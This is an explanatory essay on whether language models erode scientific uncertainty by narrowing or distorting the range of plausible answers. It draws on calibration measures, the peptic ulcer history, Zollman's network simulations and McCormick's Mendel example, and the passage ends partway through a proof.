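# Can AI Systems Erode Scientific Uncertainty by Narrowing or Distorting the Range of Plausible Answers?

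## Scientific uncertainty, language models and calibration

A research question is scientifically uncertain when the evidence still permits more than one answer. This is an ordinary part of research. Physicians may have two accounts of what causes a disease, and climate scientists give a range for future warming. Many philosophers of science hold that having several plausible answers is useful to a field, because researchers who favor different answers run different experiments.

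People now ask language models many such questions. These models are computer systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model usually answers in a few fluent paragraphs, which may or may not reflect the range of answers that the evidence supports. The question is whether AI systems can erode scientific uncertainty by narrowing or distorting that range.

Critics have described the danger at several scales. At the level of a single exchange, McCormick (2026), in *Position*, a paper on machine learning in science, uses "narrative collapse" to mean reporting one story when several incompatible mechanisms fit the evidence. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, warn that if models produce similar texts for everyone, most people will see much the same information and the rest may be forgotten.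 Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett, in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn of scientific monocultures, in which a few methods, questions and viewpoints crowd out the others and leave science less inventive and more prone to error.

### What "uncertainty" covers

Uncertainty is simplest when it concerns a single claim. India's 2014 survey put the country's tiger population between 1,945 and 2,491, with a mean estimate of 2,226. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) cites this range in a review of how institutions report uncertainty. It distinguishes direct uncertainty of this kind from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the evidence behind the figure. For example, the 50% chance that a covered coin shows heads expresses direct uncertainty, while the possibility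 that someone supplied a two-headed coin is a source of indirect uncertainty about the 50% figure.

Rival hypotheses, by contrast, do not lie along one scale. A specialist who is unsure whether an asteroid impact or volcanism caused the dinosaurs' extinction has no midpoint to report. An answer can omit one of the hypotheses entirely, and a complete list may also need an entry for an explanation that nobody has thought of yet.

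Experts may also disagree with one another. Before the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, some intelligence officers put the chance that he was inside at 30 or 40%, and others at 80 or 90%. Van der Bles and colleagues recount that Barack Obama ended the discussion by calling it "basically 50–50", a figure neither group had offered. Estimates can also differ by far more than their stated uncertainty. One household survey estimated 601,027 violent deaths in the Iraq war up to June 2006, with a 95% confidence interval of 426,369 to 793,663, while another estimated 151,000, with a range of 104,000 to 223,000. The two ranges do not overlap, so a reader who saw only one survey would have an error margin but would not know how unsettled the matter was.

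Expert opinion can be divided without being evenly split. About 97% of climate scientists endorse the theory that human activity is partly responsible for recent warming. In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén distinguishes consensus, which leaves a non-negligible share of experts unconvinced, from unanimity, in which virtually no expert disagrees. A summary that omits the remaining few percent of climate scientists misrepresents expert opinion slightly, but far less than one that gives them half the space.

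Finally, some questions stay open even after researchers collect all the available data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The bill rules out six oranges, but if the shopper bought some of each fruit, four combinations are possible, from one orange and eight apples to four oranges and two apples. More copies of the bill wouldn't narrow these down, but counting the fruit would settle the question because each combination has a different total. Philosophers call this underdetermination. It is transient if future evidence could resolve it and permanent if no possible evidence could. McCormick argues that much research on large observational datasets has the same problem, because many mechanisms could produce the same measurements.

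### Resolving uncertainty and eroding it

A new measurement, experiment or proof can resolve scientific uncertainty by ruling out answers, so a narrower range of plausible answers is not a problem in itself. Uncertainty erodes when answers drop out of circulation even though the evidence has not changed.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is a very clean case of resolved uncertainty. Until November 2026 it had strong support from numerical checks but no proof. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement issued the next day by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools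 confirmed that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that 175,187 modules compiled without an error and rested on only three standard axioms. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a programming assistant built on a language model, but the doubt ended because there was now a proof that outsiders could test. The presence of AI therefore does not by itself make a loss of doubt suspect.

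Empirical science rarely produces final answers. In the nineteenth century, the miasma theory, which blamed disease on bad air, fitted the observations that foul districts were sicker and that cleaning them up often improved health. Germ theory fitted them too, because sewage and crowding also spread microbes. According to McCormick, more cases of the same kind could not have decided between the two theories. New kinds of evidence did, including comparisons of cholera between water sources, the isolation and culture of microbes, and experimental inoculation.

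The erosion of uncertainty is much older than AI and requires no dishonesty. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It removed or left unclear expressions of uncertainty that were in the underlying intelligence assessments. An official inquiry, the Butler Review, found no deliberate distortion, but a serious weakness in how the dossier conveyed the limits of the intelligence. Nobody had learned anything about Iraq in the meantime that could justify the more certain tone.

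Agreement alone is a poor sign of which process has taken place. Miller points out in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that a research community can reach consensus for many reasons, including a common foe or a shared bias. Hawks, in *Consilience, convergence, and consensus*, reports a complaint by Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, that the public takes "scientific consensus" to mean something like the result of an opinion poll, while Thorp thinks scientists mean something much deeper than a popularity contest. If many researchers came to favour one hypothesis because the same model had recommended it to each of them, a poll would show a consensus, but the evidence would be no stronger than before.

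A doctor who has not read a drug's trials rightly loses some doubt after reading an accurate summary of them, because the evidence is new to the doctor even though the field has had it for years. An AI answer should therefore be judged against the range that the field's evidence supports, not against how unsure the reader was beforehand.

McCormick concedes that scientific communities have always settled on "the" story too early, but language models now make such stories quick and easy to produce in bulk. How often models produce them is, by McCormick's own account, an empirical question, and the answer will vary with the model, the prompt and the task.

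### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as short pieces, each a word or part of a word. It uses all the text so far, including the user's question, to calculate the probability that each piece in its vocabulary comes next. A program draws one piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a marker for the end of the answer. A reasoning model is trained during post-training to write out intermediate steps before it answers, and it generates those steps in the same way.

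A language model can generate an answer without a table of hypotheses and the support for each. It assigns probabilities to continuations of a text, and these probabilities reflect wording as well as substance. For example, "the cause is A" and "most researchers favour A" compete for probability although they point to the same answer. The model generates a phrase such as "I am 60% sure" in the same way, so the stated percentage need not match the probability that the model gave to the answer.

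The way a program picks among a language model's possible continuations can narrow the range of answers, even when the model itself stays the same. A setting called temperature controls this choice. If three continuations lead to different answers, with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10%, then at a temperature of 1 the program picks the answers in those proportions. At 0.5, it squares the probabilities and rescales them to total 100%, which gives 78, 20 and 2%. At zero, it always picks the most likely answer.

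Post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, can have a similar effect. In one common form, people or automatic graders compare answers, and an algorithm raises the probability of the kind they prefer. If this doubles the odds of the leading answer, a split of 60/30/10 becomes 75/19/6. After three doublings it is 92/6/2. These figures are illustrative, but the direction fits what researchers report. According to the survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), models that have not yet had this training partly mirror the spread of opinions in their training text. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) attributes models' frequent convergence on a narrow set of safe continuations to preference training. That paper is about fiction, and the predictability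 that is a fault there may not be one in answers to a scientific question. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) remark in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a concentrated set of answers can be entirely appropriate when the people it is meant to represent strongly agree.

### Calibration

Scientists expect a prediction to come with a measure of its reliability. Weather forecasts include probabilities and experimental results include error bars, as Highfield (2026) notes in a *How Science Works* article on whether neural networks could do the same. Calibration is how closely this stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days and it rains on about 70 of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level.

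To put one number on the mismatch, researchers sort a model's answers into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

The sum runs over the groups, where nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total number of answers. For example, a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 percentage points in the first group and zero in the second. Each group holds half the answers, so the error is ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10 percentage points.

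Calibration error can be low even when the confidence scores don't show which answers are more reliable. The same model got 130 of its 200 answers right. If it had given every answer 65% confidence, its error would have been zero, but users could not have told that the first hundred answers were more likely to be right. The formula also ignores the sign of each gap, so overconfidence and excessive caution of the same size raise the error equally.

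The bigger obstacle for science is that measuring calibration requires knowing the correct answers. Researchers measure it on questions about settled facts, but the answers to live disputes are not yet known. McCormick argues that when the available data cannot settle a question at all, a single calibrated figure can mislead readers into thinking that more data of the same kind would help.

### Sixty, thirty, ten

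Suppose that 60% of specialists favour answer A to a question, 30% favour B and 10% favour C. These shares are not necessarily the probabilities that each answer is right. Take a simpler yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely at the start, and a hundred specialists who judge independently and are each right 55% of the time. If they split 60 to 40, the odds that the majority is right are (0.55/0.45)²⁰, or about 55 to 1. But if the sixty all took their view from one textbook, their agreement would be no stronger evidence than the textbook alone. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume here that the shares do equal the probabilities, so that over 1,000 questions of this type, the leading answer is right 600 times, the second 300 and the third 100.

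If a question has three plausible answers, A, B and C, a model that always replies "A, 60% likely" has zero calibration error as long as it is right 60% of the time. But everyone who asks hears only about A. They can infer a 40% chance that A is wrong, without learning that B and C are the alternatives.

A second model picks each reader's answer at random in the proportions 60/30/10 and states the matching probability with it. About 600 people get A, 300 get B and 100 get C. This model is also perfectly calibrated. All three answers reach some readers, but each person still gets only one answer at a time, and someone who asks five times has only a 41% chance of seeing C. Varying the answers also makes the model less accurate. It is right 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time, so it will score well below the model that always answers A on any test that counts correct answers.

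A third model lists all three answers to everyone. Readers get the full picture if it also gives each answer's share, but without the shares they may well assume the shares are equal.

Research on aligning AI with human values calls the second design, which matches the shares found in a population, distributional pluralism. It calls the third, which covers the range of supported views, Overton pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the difference with an invented 50/30/20 split over car-free streets, and stress that success at one aim does not establish success at the other. Both ideas come from work on opinions and values, where the goal is to represent a population's views. In science, a population's views are a proxy for the evidence and sometimes represent it poorly.

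To compare ranges, researchers need a measure of spread. The effective number of answers is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable a draw is:

effective number = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answer i. Three equally common answers give an effective number of 3, and if everyone hears A, the number is 1. The 60/30/10 split has an entropy of 0.898 and so an effective number of about 2.45, which means it is as varied as slightly under two and a half equally common answers.

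A model's score depends on what is counted. Across 1,000 readers, the always-A model scores 1 and the sampling model scores 2.45. The listing model sends every reader the same text, so a researcher who counted distinct texts would also give it a 1 and rank it among the narrowest, even though only its readers are each told all three answers. Counting the claims inside each text would reverse that ranking.

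### How a reported range can go wrong

The table below compares the distortions with the 60/30/10 split. The last column gives the total variation distance, which is the share of the total that would have to move from one answer to another to restore the original split.

| Reported range | A / B / C (%) | Effective number | Distance from 60/30/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 60 / 30 / 10 | 2.45 | 0 |
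| Narrowing | 90 / 9 / 1 | 1.43 | 0.30 |
| False balance | 33 / 33 / 33 | 3.00 | 0.27 |
| Shifted centre | 30 / 60 / 10 | 2.45 | 0.30 |

Critics of language models are mostly concerned with narrowing. The opposite distortion is false balance, in which the range of answers presented is wider than the evidence supports. Presenting more answers, the obvious remedy for narrowing, can cause it. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen and colleagues propose models that output every reasonable answer instead of picking one, but warn that defining "reasonable" badly would produce false balance. People also create false balance on purpose, as "merchants of doubt" do when they play up uncertainty for strategic ends.

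When the centre shifts, the range of answers stays as wide but the wrong answers get the most weight. The effective number does not detect this, since 30/60/10 is just as varied as 60/30/10. The distance does, but it also changes when the range narrows, so a careful study needs both measures. Even then, an average may hide errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two equally large groups, one favouring an option by 80 to 20 and the other opposing it by the same margin. A model that swaps the two groups reproduces the overall 50/50 split but misreports each group by 60 points. A model could similarly report the overall balance of a medical dispute correctly but attribute the physicians' view to surgeons.

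The table does not show the loss of hedges, which are words such as "may" or "suggests" that mark a claim as tentative. "A may be the cause" and "A is the cause" name the same single answer, so the effective number is 1 for both, but the second sentence has dropped the only sign that the question is open. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies this as "certainty distortion" in texts that language models have rewritten. To detect it, researchers have to compare how certain each claim sounds in the source and in the rewritten version.

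## Peptic ulcers: the argument that disagreement helps research

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. Its major cause is a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, which antibiotics can eliminate. But in the mid-twentieth century, most physicians blamed stomach acid or stress, and hardly anyone worked on the bacterial explanation. Philosophers of science often cite this as a case of a field agreeing too early.

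The bacterial explanation dates from 1875, and the acid explanation appeared at almost the same time. Over the next decades several researchers saw spiral organisms in the stomachs of humans, dogs and cats. But antacids relieved symptoms from 1915 onwards, which encouraged work on acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study that looked for bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy and the rest with digestive complaints. He found none and attributed the earlier sightings to contamination.

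Palmer had used a stain that shows spiral bacteria poorly. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, point out that two other researchers had already warned against the method and recommended a silver stain, and that Palmer cited their paper.

In 1979 the pathologist Robin Warren saw the bacteria in a human stomach. Barry Marshall then studied 100 patients and found them only in people with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. Colleagues were sceptical, partly because of Palmer's result. Marshall eventually drank a solution of the bacteria and fell ill. Other groups repeated the findings, and in 2005 Warren and Marshall received the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

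### Was Palmer's study to blame?

The bacterial hypothesis had very little support even before Palmer's study, which is usually said to have ended serious interest in it and set the field back about thirty years. Radomski and colleagues checked this account by searching 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before the study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed them at any length. Words containing "acid" appeared in 145.

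There were several reasons for this. Early researchers had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not repeat their results. From 1943 surgeons treated ulcers by cutting the vagus nerve, which reduces acid, and the operation worked fairly well. Ulcers also became much more common among soldiers during the Second World War, which suggested that stress was a cause. By 1950 many physicians thought that ulcers had several causes at once, so the field was not simply choosing between acid and bacteria.

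The search covered only English-language papers indexed in PubMed, and citation records from the period are too sparse to show how many researchers relied on Palmer. Even so, the search undermines the ulcer story as an example of one misleading result spreading through a field. Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians can easily find a better example, because more people criticize a result that everyone reads.

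But whatever the cause, a correct hypothesis went almost unstudied for decades. In an earlier paper, Šešelja and Christian Straßer argued that it was still worth pursuing in the 1950s, because its defenders could answer each main objection. If they are right, the range of answers in the ulcer literature was narrower than the evidence justified. The word counts do not show when the range narrowed, or whether the bacterial hypothesis was ever popular in the first half of the twentieth century.

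### A model of researchers who share results

The philosopher Kevin Zollman published the best-known model of early agreement in 2007, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. It begins with four medical researchers who can use an old treatment, whose success rate everyone knows, or try a new one. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each uses the treatment they favour, so only the last two test the new one.

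Suppose the new treatment is better, but both tests happen to go slightly against it. Each result had a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Researchers who hear both results should multiply their odds that it is better by (0.4/0.6)², or about 0.44. The most optimistic of the four researchers drops from 66% to 46%, the others end up lower still, and nobody tests the new treatment again. If the optimist had known only one of the results, their estimate would have been about 56%, and they would have run another test, which might have corrected the mistake.

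The mistake of favouring the old treatment lasts because using it produces no information about the new one. People who wrongly favour the new treatment tend to correct their mistake, since they keep collecting data on it.

Zollman then simulated larger groups on a computer, using a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. The old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. The simulated researchers, or agents, know only that the new treatment's rate is either 50.1 or 49.9%. Each starts with a random belief about which it is. In every round, an agent uses its preferred treatment 1,000 times, sees its own results and those of its neighbours in the network, and updates its belief. After a batch of results from the new treatment, the update is:

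new odds = old odds × (0.501/0.499)^(successes − failures)

A typical batch of 501 successes and 499 failures multiplies the odds by only 1.008. But chance typically shifts the number of successes by about 16 in either direction, so about 46% of batches make the better treatment look worse. A run ends when every agent uses the old treatment or when every agent is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

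Zollman compared three kinds of network, running each 10,000 times. In a cycle, the agents form a ring and each hears only from the two beside it. A wheel is a cycle in which one agent also exchanges results with everyone. In a complete network, all agents see all results. The cycle settled on the better treatment most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster.

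Complete networks fail more often because a run of unlucky results reaches everyone at once. After disappointing results, about four times as many agents changed treatment in a complete six-agent network as in the most reliable six-agent one. In a sparse network, some agents never see those results and keep testing the new treatment, and their later findings can lead the others to return to it.

In a later version of the model, agents could consider any success rate, and some began with very firm beliefs. Like sparse communication, firm beliefs kept agents from abandoning the better treatment after a few bad results. But agents who were both stubborn and poorly informed often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. In these models, groups therefore benefit from "transient diversity", which is disagreement that lasts long enough for them to test their options and then ends.

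### How hard the problem has to be

The result depends on how small the difference between 50 and 50.1% is. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with many other values. With ten agents, the cycle's advantage over the complete network was under two percentage points when the better treatment had a success rate of 51%, and it had vanished at 52.5%.

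The reason is that shielding agents from misleading results has little value when those results are rare. If the better treatment succeeds 51% of the time, about a quarter of batches make it look worse, but at 52.5% only about one in twenty do. A typical batch at 52.5% also multiplies the odds in favor of the better treatment by about 150, so a single round can nearly settle the matter.

Sparse networks are also less useful in larger groups. With 100 agents and the original success rates, the complete network found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in all of them. But the cycle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network. Smaller batches of data made sparse networks more useful. Limited communication therefore helps mainly when a few researchers with little data are comparing options that are nearly equal.

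Rosenstock and colleagues also suggest that, rather than ignore good data, some researchers in that position could keep working on the less popular option, or the field could demand more evidence before it drops a theory. They accept that every model they examined needs some transient diversity, and question only whether less communication is a good way to get it. In a later review of such models, Zollman (2025) likewise concludes that a network's structure has no simple relationship to what its members come to believe.

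### Mill, Kitcher and Longino

The idea that dissent is useful is much older than these simulations. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a rejected opinion may be true, or may contain some truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if it is false, he thought, people who never have to answer it forget the grounds for their own view. But he also expected more questions to be settled as knowledge improved, and he called this narrowing of opinion "at once inevitable and indispensable".

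Philip Kitcher's work on the division of cognitive labour, from 1990, concerns how scientists choose what to work on. Suppose that exactly one of two approaches can work, with a 70% chance that it is X and a 30% chance that it is Y, and that thirty researchers are enough to make the right approach succeed. A hundred researchers who all choose the likelier approach will succeed 70% of the time. If seventy work on X and thirty on Y, the field is certain to succeed. (The numbers are illustrative.)

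Kitcher argues that competition for credit might lead a field to such a split. If the researchers on the winning approach share the credit equally, the expected share is 0.7 divided by the number working on X for each researcher on X, and 0.3 divided by the number working on Y for each researcher on Y. These shares are equal when the researchers divide 70 to 30. Some scientists will therefore choose the less promising approach because it is less crowded. In Zollman's model, by contrast, all agents pursue the approach they think best, and the division lasts because they have seen different evidence.

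Helen Longino argues that scientists interpret data using background assumptions, which a group may never notice if all its members share them. People with other assumptions can expose them through criticism, provided that the field has places to publish it, some shared standards, and a habit of responding to critics whatever their status. Ulcer research fell short on the last of these. A published paper had warned about the stain, and Palmer knew the paper, but the warning changed nothing.

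### When disagreement does harm

None of these arguments makes a minority view likely to be true. In most disputes over a factual question, at least one side is wrong, and the time its members spend on their theory is wasted unless the field learns something from it. The Greek doctor John Lykoudis treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from 1958, could not get the results published and was eventually fined. Lykoudis was largely right, but the authorities may have found it hard to distinguish him from an unorthodox doctor with a useless treatment.

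Disagreement also delays action. In the simulation with 100 agents, the cycle was less than one percentage point more accurate but took almost a hundred times as long. During those extra rounds, some patients continue to receive the worse treatment. This may not matter much for a minor illness with two similar drugs, but it would in an epidemic.

Companies can also manufacture disagreement. In the same year as Palmer's study, American tobacco companies took out newspaper advertisements questioning the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. For decades they paid for research and publicity that kept the question looking open. Zollman's model doesn't include this kind of disagreement, because its agents all report their results honestly and want to find the better treatment. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner used a similar model but added biased agents who only try to win others over. Rosenstock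 and colleagues note that better connected networks do better in this case, the reverse of Zollman's result.

The value of an ongoing dispute therefore depends on whether the participants are gathering evidence that could settle it. A summary that reports the dispute but not the state of the evidence could help a tobacco company as much as a neglected researcher.

### Monocultures and ambiguity collapse

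Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett apply the case for diversity to AI in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. They identify four roles that scientists imagine for AI: summarising the literature and proposing hypotheses, standing in for human subjects or other data sources, analysing large datasets, and judging papers and grant applications. Scientists are drawn to all four because AI seems faster and less biased than people.

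They worry that scientists who trust such tools will not notice what the tools leave out. They describe three illusions of understanding. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do. They may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools. And they may think a tool has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and its developers' choices. A field under the second illusion could lose hypotheses without anyone noticing, because its members would still believe they were searching widely. More accurate models would not necessarily help, because scientists may trust them even more.

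As Messeri and Crockett make clear, these arguments are about a risk. Others have counted papers to try to determine whether research topics have in fact narrowed.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a similar loss in the meaning of words. Ambiguity collapse occurs when a term has several legitimate interpretations but a language model settles on one, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally decide. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that a state law prohibited for depicting "sex acts". A yes-or-no answer about the Bible, for example, hides that it is a borderline case.

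Social scientists who sort interview passages into themes often argue over the ones that fit badly, and these arguments can lead them to revise the themes. If a model sorts the passages, the arguments may never happen. Similarly, when a model marks posts as "toxic", its labels build one interpretation of the word into the dataset, and later studies may treat those labels as fact.

People and institutions also settle ambiguous terms, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think language models differ because so many people consult the same system, users tend to take its answer as final, and there is usually no identifiable author or procedure to challenge. They accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how often the harm occurs. The ambiguity they discuss also differs from the uncertainty about ulcers, because better evidence could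 show what causes ulcers, but no experiment can show which legitimate definition of "toxic" is right.

### From a network of researchers to a shared AI adviser

A popular language model could be compared to the hub of Zollman's wheel. Bala and Goyal studied a similar network, in which everyone sees the results of a "royal family". Without the royal family, an endless line of agents who hear only from their neighbours is certain to find the better option, given mild conditions on their starting beliefs. With it, the group can fail, because unlucky results from the family can mislead everyone.

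But parts of this analogy fit badly. The hub in Zollman's model runs its own experiments and passes on the results, while a language model mostly passes on conclusions drawn from other people's work. Users could also learn from a language model that two treatments are still in contention, which no agent in the network can communicate. Having a hub also isn't the main problem in Zollman's simulations. The wheel was more reliable than the complete network, which has no hub, and the total amount of communication mattered more than how unequally it was distributed.

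Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) come closer to testing a shared adviser in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, though they use a different kind of model. Each of 100 research teams has a strategy of 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to use a particular prediction method or animal model. The value of each decision depends on nine others, so a choice that helps one team may hurt another. In each round, a team may copy its most successful neighbour, change one decision within its own expertise or ask the AI. The AI advises on ten of the decisions and recommends what the most successful team is currently doing.

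These communities had 25% less diversity of strategy on average than identical communities without AI. They still did better in the end if the AI's ten decisions were largely independent of the other ten and the teams did not consult the AI too often. When the two sets of decisions were interdependent, the AI made little difference at best, and heavy use did harm. Teams with broad expertise often gained at first but ended up worse off than they would have been without the AI, because everyone had converged too soon on a middling strategy.

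Fazelpour and colleagues also tried two remedies. Recommending a random choice from the top tenth of teams helped only with problems that could be split up in this way. Advice tailored to each team helped with a much wider range of problems and often preserved diversity, but it required an AI that knew each team's situation and the exact value of every possible change.

Their simulation concerns how teams work, and the teams hold no beliefs about what is true. They can also see at once whether a recommendation improves their results, so bad advice only wastes a round. The fall in diversity therefore happened without the AI deceiving anyone. We cannot tell from this model how much worse things get when researchers cannot check the advice.

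What an adviser communicates may matter as much as how many people hear it. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulated the eighteenth-century dispute over combustion. One theory held that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, so burnt material should lose mass. The other held that burning takes up oxygen, so mass can increase. Eight agents observed gas uptake and eight observed changes in mass. When they shared only what each theory predicted, the gas observers came to favour phlogiston and the mass observers oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups favoured oxygen.

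More communication corrected an error here because the mass observers had evidence that the others lacked. Hallgren and colleagues conclude that an AI system meant to help science should be able to hold several theories at once and report its support for each. But their agents follow fixed mathematical rules, and language models may respond to other things. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) put language models into networks and found that adding one sentence to the starting prompt improved performance by more than three times the largest difference linked to the length of the paths between agents.

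## Mendel's peas: several mechanisms fit the data, one gets reported

Ulcer research took several decades to settle on acid and stress as the causes. In a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Tyler McCormick, a statistician and sociologist at the University of Washington, describes a much quicker way to lose an explanation. He describes narrative collapse, in which a language model reports only one of several explanations that fit the data. The paper's main example is the work of Gregor Mendel, who discovered basic rules of inheritance in the nineteenth century by crossing pea plants.

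### What it means to identify an answer

Scientists rarely observe a mechanism directly. A nineteenth-century doctor could record smells, damp and deaths in a district but not the microbes that caused the deaths, and Mendel could see a pea's colour but not what the plant had inherited. McCormick calls such observations proxies. Different mechanisms may produce the same proxies in the same proportions, and all those that do make up the set compatible with the data.

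The data identify the answer to a question if every mechanism in this set gives the same answer. They partially identify it if the answers differ but stay within known limits. For example, every mechanism in the set might imply that a drug saves between two and five lives per thousand patients.

The same data can be enough to answer one question but not another. The miasma and germ theories both implied that clearing sewage from a street would reduce disease, so observers could expect this without knowing which theory was right. But the theories made different predictions about whether water with no bad smell could spread cholera.

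Better instruments do not necessarily help distinguish between mechanisms. If a reading depends on a hidden quantity S, an account that uses log S instead, with the instrument's scale adjusted to match, predicts exactly the same readings. But the two accounts describe different mechanisms, because an effect proportional to S is not proportional to log S.

### Two explanations for 6,000 peas

Mendel crossed plants that had wrinkled green peas with plants that had round yellow ones. All the offspring had round yellow peas. When he crossed these hybrids with one another, the second generation had all four combinations of shape and colour, in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1.

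In modern terms, Mendel proposed that each plant carries two hereditary factors for shape and two for colour, and passes on one of each at random. Round is dominant, so a pea is wrinkled only if it inherits two wrinkled factors. Each hybrid passes on a wrinkled factor half the time, so a quarter of the second generation is wrinkled and three quarters are round. By the same reasoning, three quarters are yellow. Shape and colour are inherited independently, so 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 of the peas are both round and yellow.

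McCormick's rival explanation replaces inheritance with two weighted coins. One makes each pea round with probability 3/4, and the other makes it yellow with probability 3/4. This also gives a 9:3:3:1 ratio, so counts from the second generation cannot distinguish the two explanations.

A testcross can distinguish Mendel's rule from the coin flips. It pairs a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant, which can pass on only wrinkled and green factors. Under Mendel's rule, half the offspring are round and half are yellow, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter. The coin flips don't depend on the parents, so they still give 9:3:3:1. The table shows the expected numbers for 6,000 second-generation peas and 1,200 from a testcross.

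| Pea | Second generation, both explanations | Testcross, Mendel's rule | Testcross, coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round, yellow | 3,375 | 300 | 675 |
| Round, green | 1,125 | 300 | 225 |
| Wrinkled, yellow | 1,125 | 300 | 225 |
| Wrinkled, green | 375 | 300 | 75 |

McCormick constructed the coin flips to match the second-generation counts and leaves out the first generation, where every pea was round and yellow. The coin flips fail on that generation, and nobody would seriously propose them. Real rival theories, such as miasma and germ theory, were much harder to tell apart.

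### Sixty neural networks

McCormick then trained small neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting numerical settings to fit examples, to predict a pea's shape and colour from those of its parents. One condition used training data only from simulated second-generation peas. The other used data from four kinds of cross, including the testcross, with each example labelled by the kind of cross it came from.

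Each condition had 60 training runs, which differed only in their random starting values and other chance elements. Every trained network predicted the offspring of a round yellow parent and a wrinkled green parent by giving a probability to each of the four kinds of pea.

To measure disagreement, McCormick averaged the predictions and calculated how far each network was from the average:

spread = (1/N) Σᵣ Σₖ |pᵣₖ − p̄ₖ|

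Here pᵣₖ is the probability that network r gave to pea type k, p̄ₖ is the average for that type, and N is the number of networks. The spread is zero if all the networks agree. McCormick concentrated on the near-best runs, whose prediction error on held-back peas was within 0.01 of the lowest in their condition. The spread among these runs fell from 0.095 to 0.029 when the data included the type of cross. A typical network's probabilities were about 5 percentage points from the average without the type of cross and about 1.5 points with it. Across all 60 runs, the spread fell from 0.189 to 0.095.

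The two conditions differed in training data as well as in the label. Networks in the second condition also trained on testcross offspring, which gave them examples of the right answer, while the training data in the first included no wrinkled green parents. The simulation therefore cannot separate the value of the label from that of the extra data. McCormick counts both as part of the experiment's design.

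Low spread also doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the first condition, the near-best networks gave round yellow peas an average probability of almost one half, whereas Mendel's rule gives one quarter. The average was more than 20 percentage points too high, even though the networks typically differed from it by only 5.

A second simulation used 20 measured variables, two of which were nearly identical. Twenty-two models of three types predicted new data about equally well, but their predictions differed widely when McCormick changed one of those two variables and held the other fixed, a combination that rarely occurred in the training data. Large datasets often have many such gaps, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of observations.

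### Why any single answer can fail

McCormick's Proposition 3 applies whenever two mechanisms fit the data but give different answers to a question. Any rule that uses the data to pick a single answer then has a worst-case error rate of at least one half.

To prove it, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the rule gives the first mechanism's answer and the second's. These probabilities are the same whichever mechanism is real, because both produce the same data. The rule cannot give both answers at once, so:

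p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1

max(1 − p₁, 1 − p₂) ≥ ½ [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂)] ≥ ½

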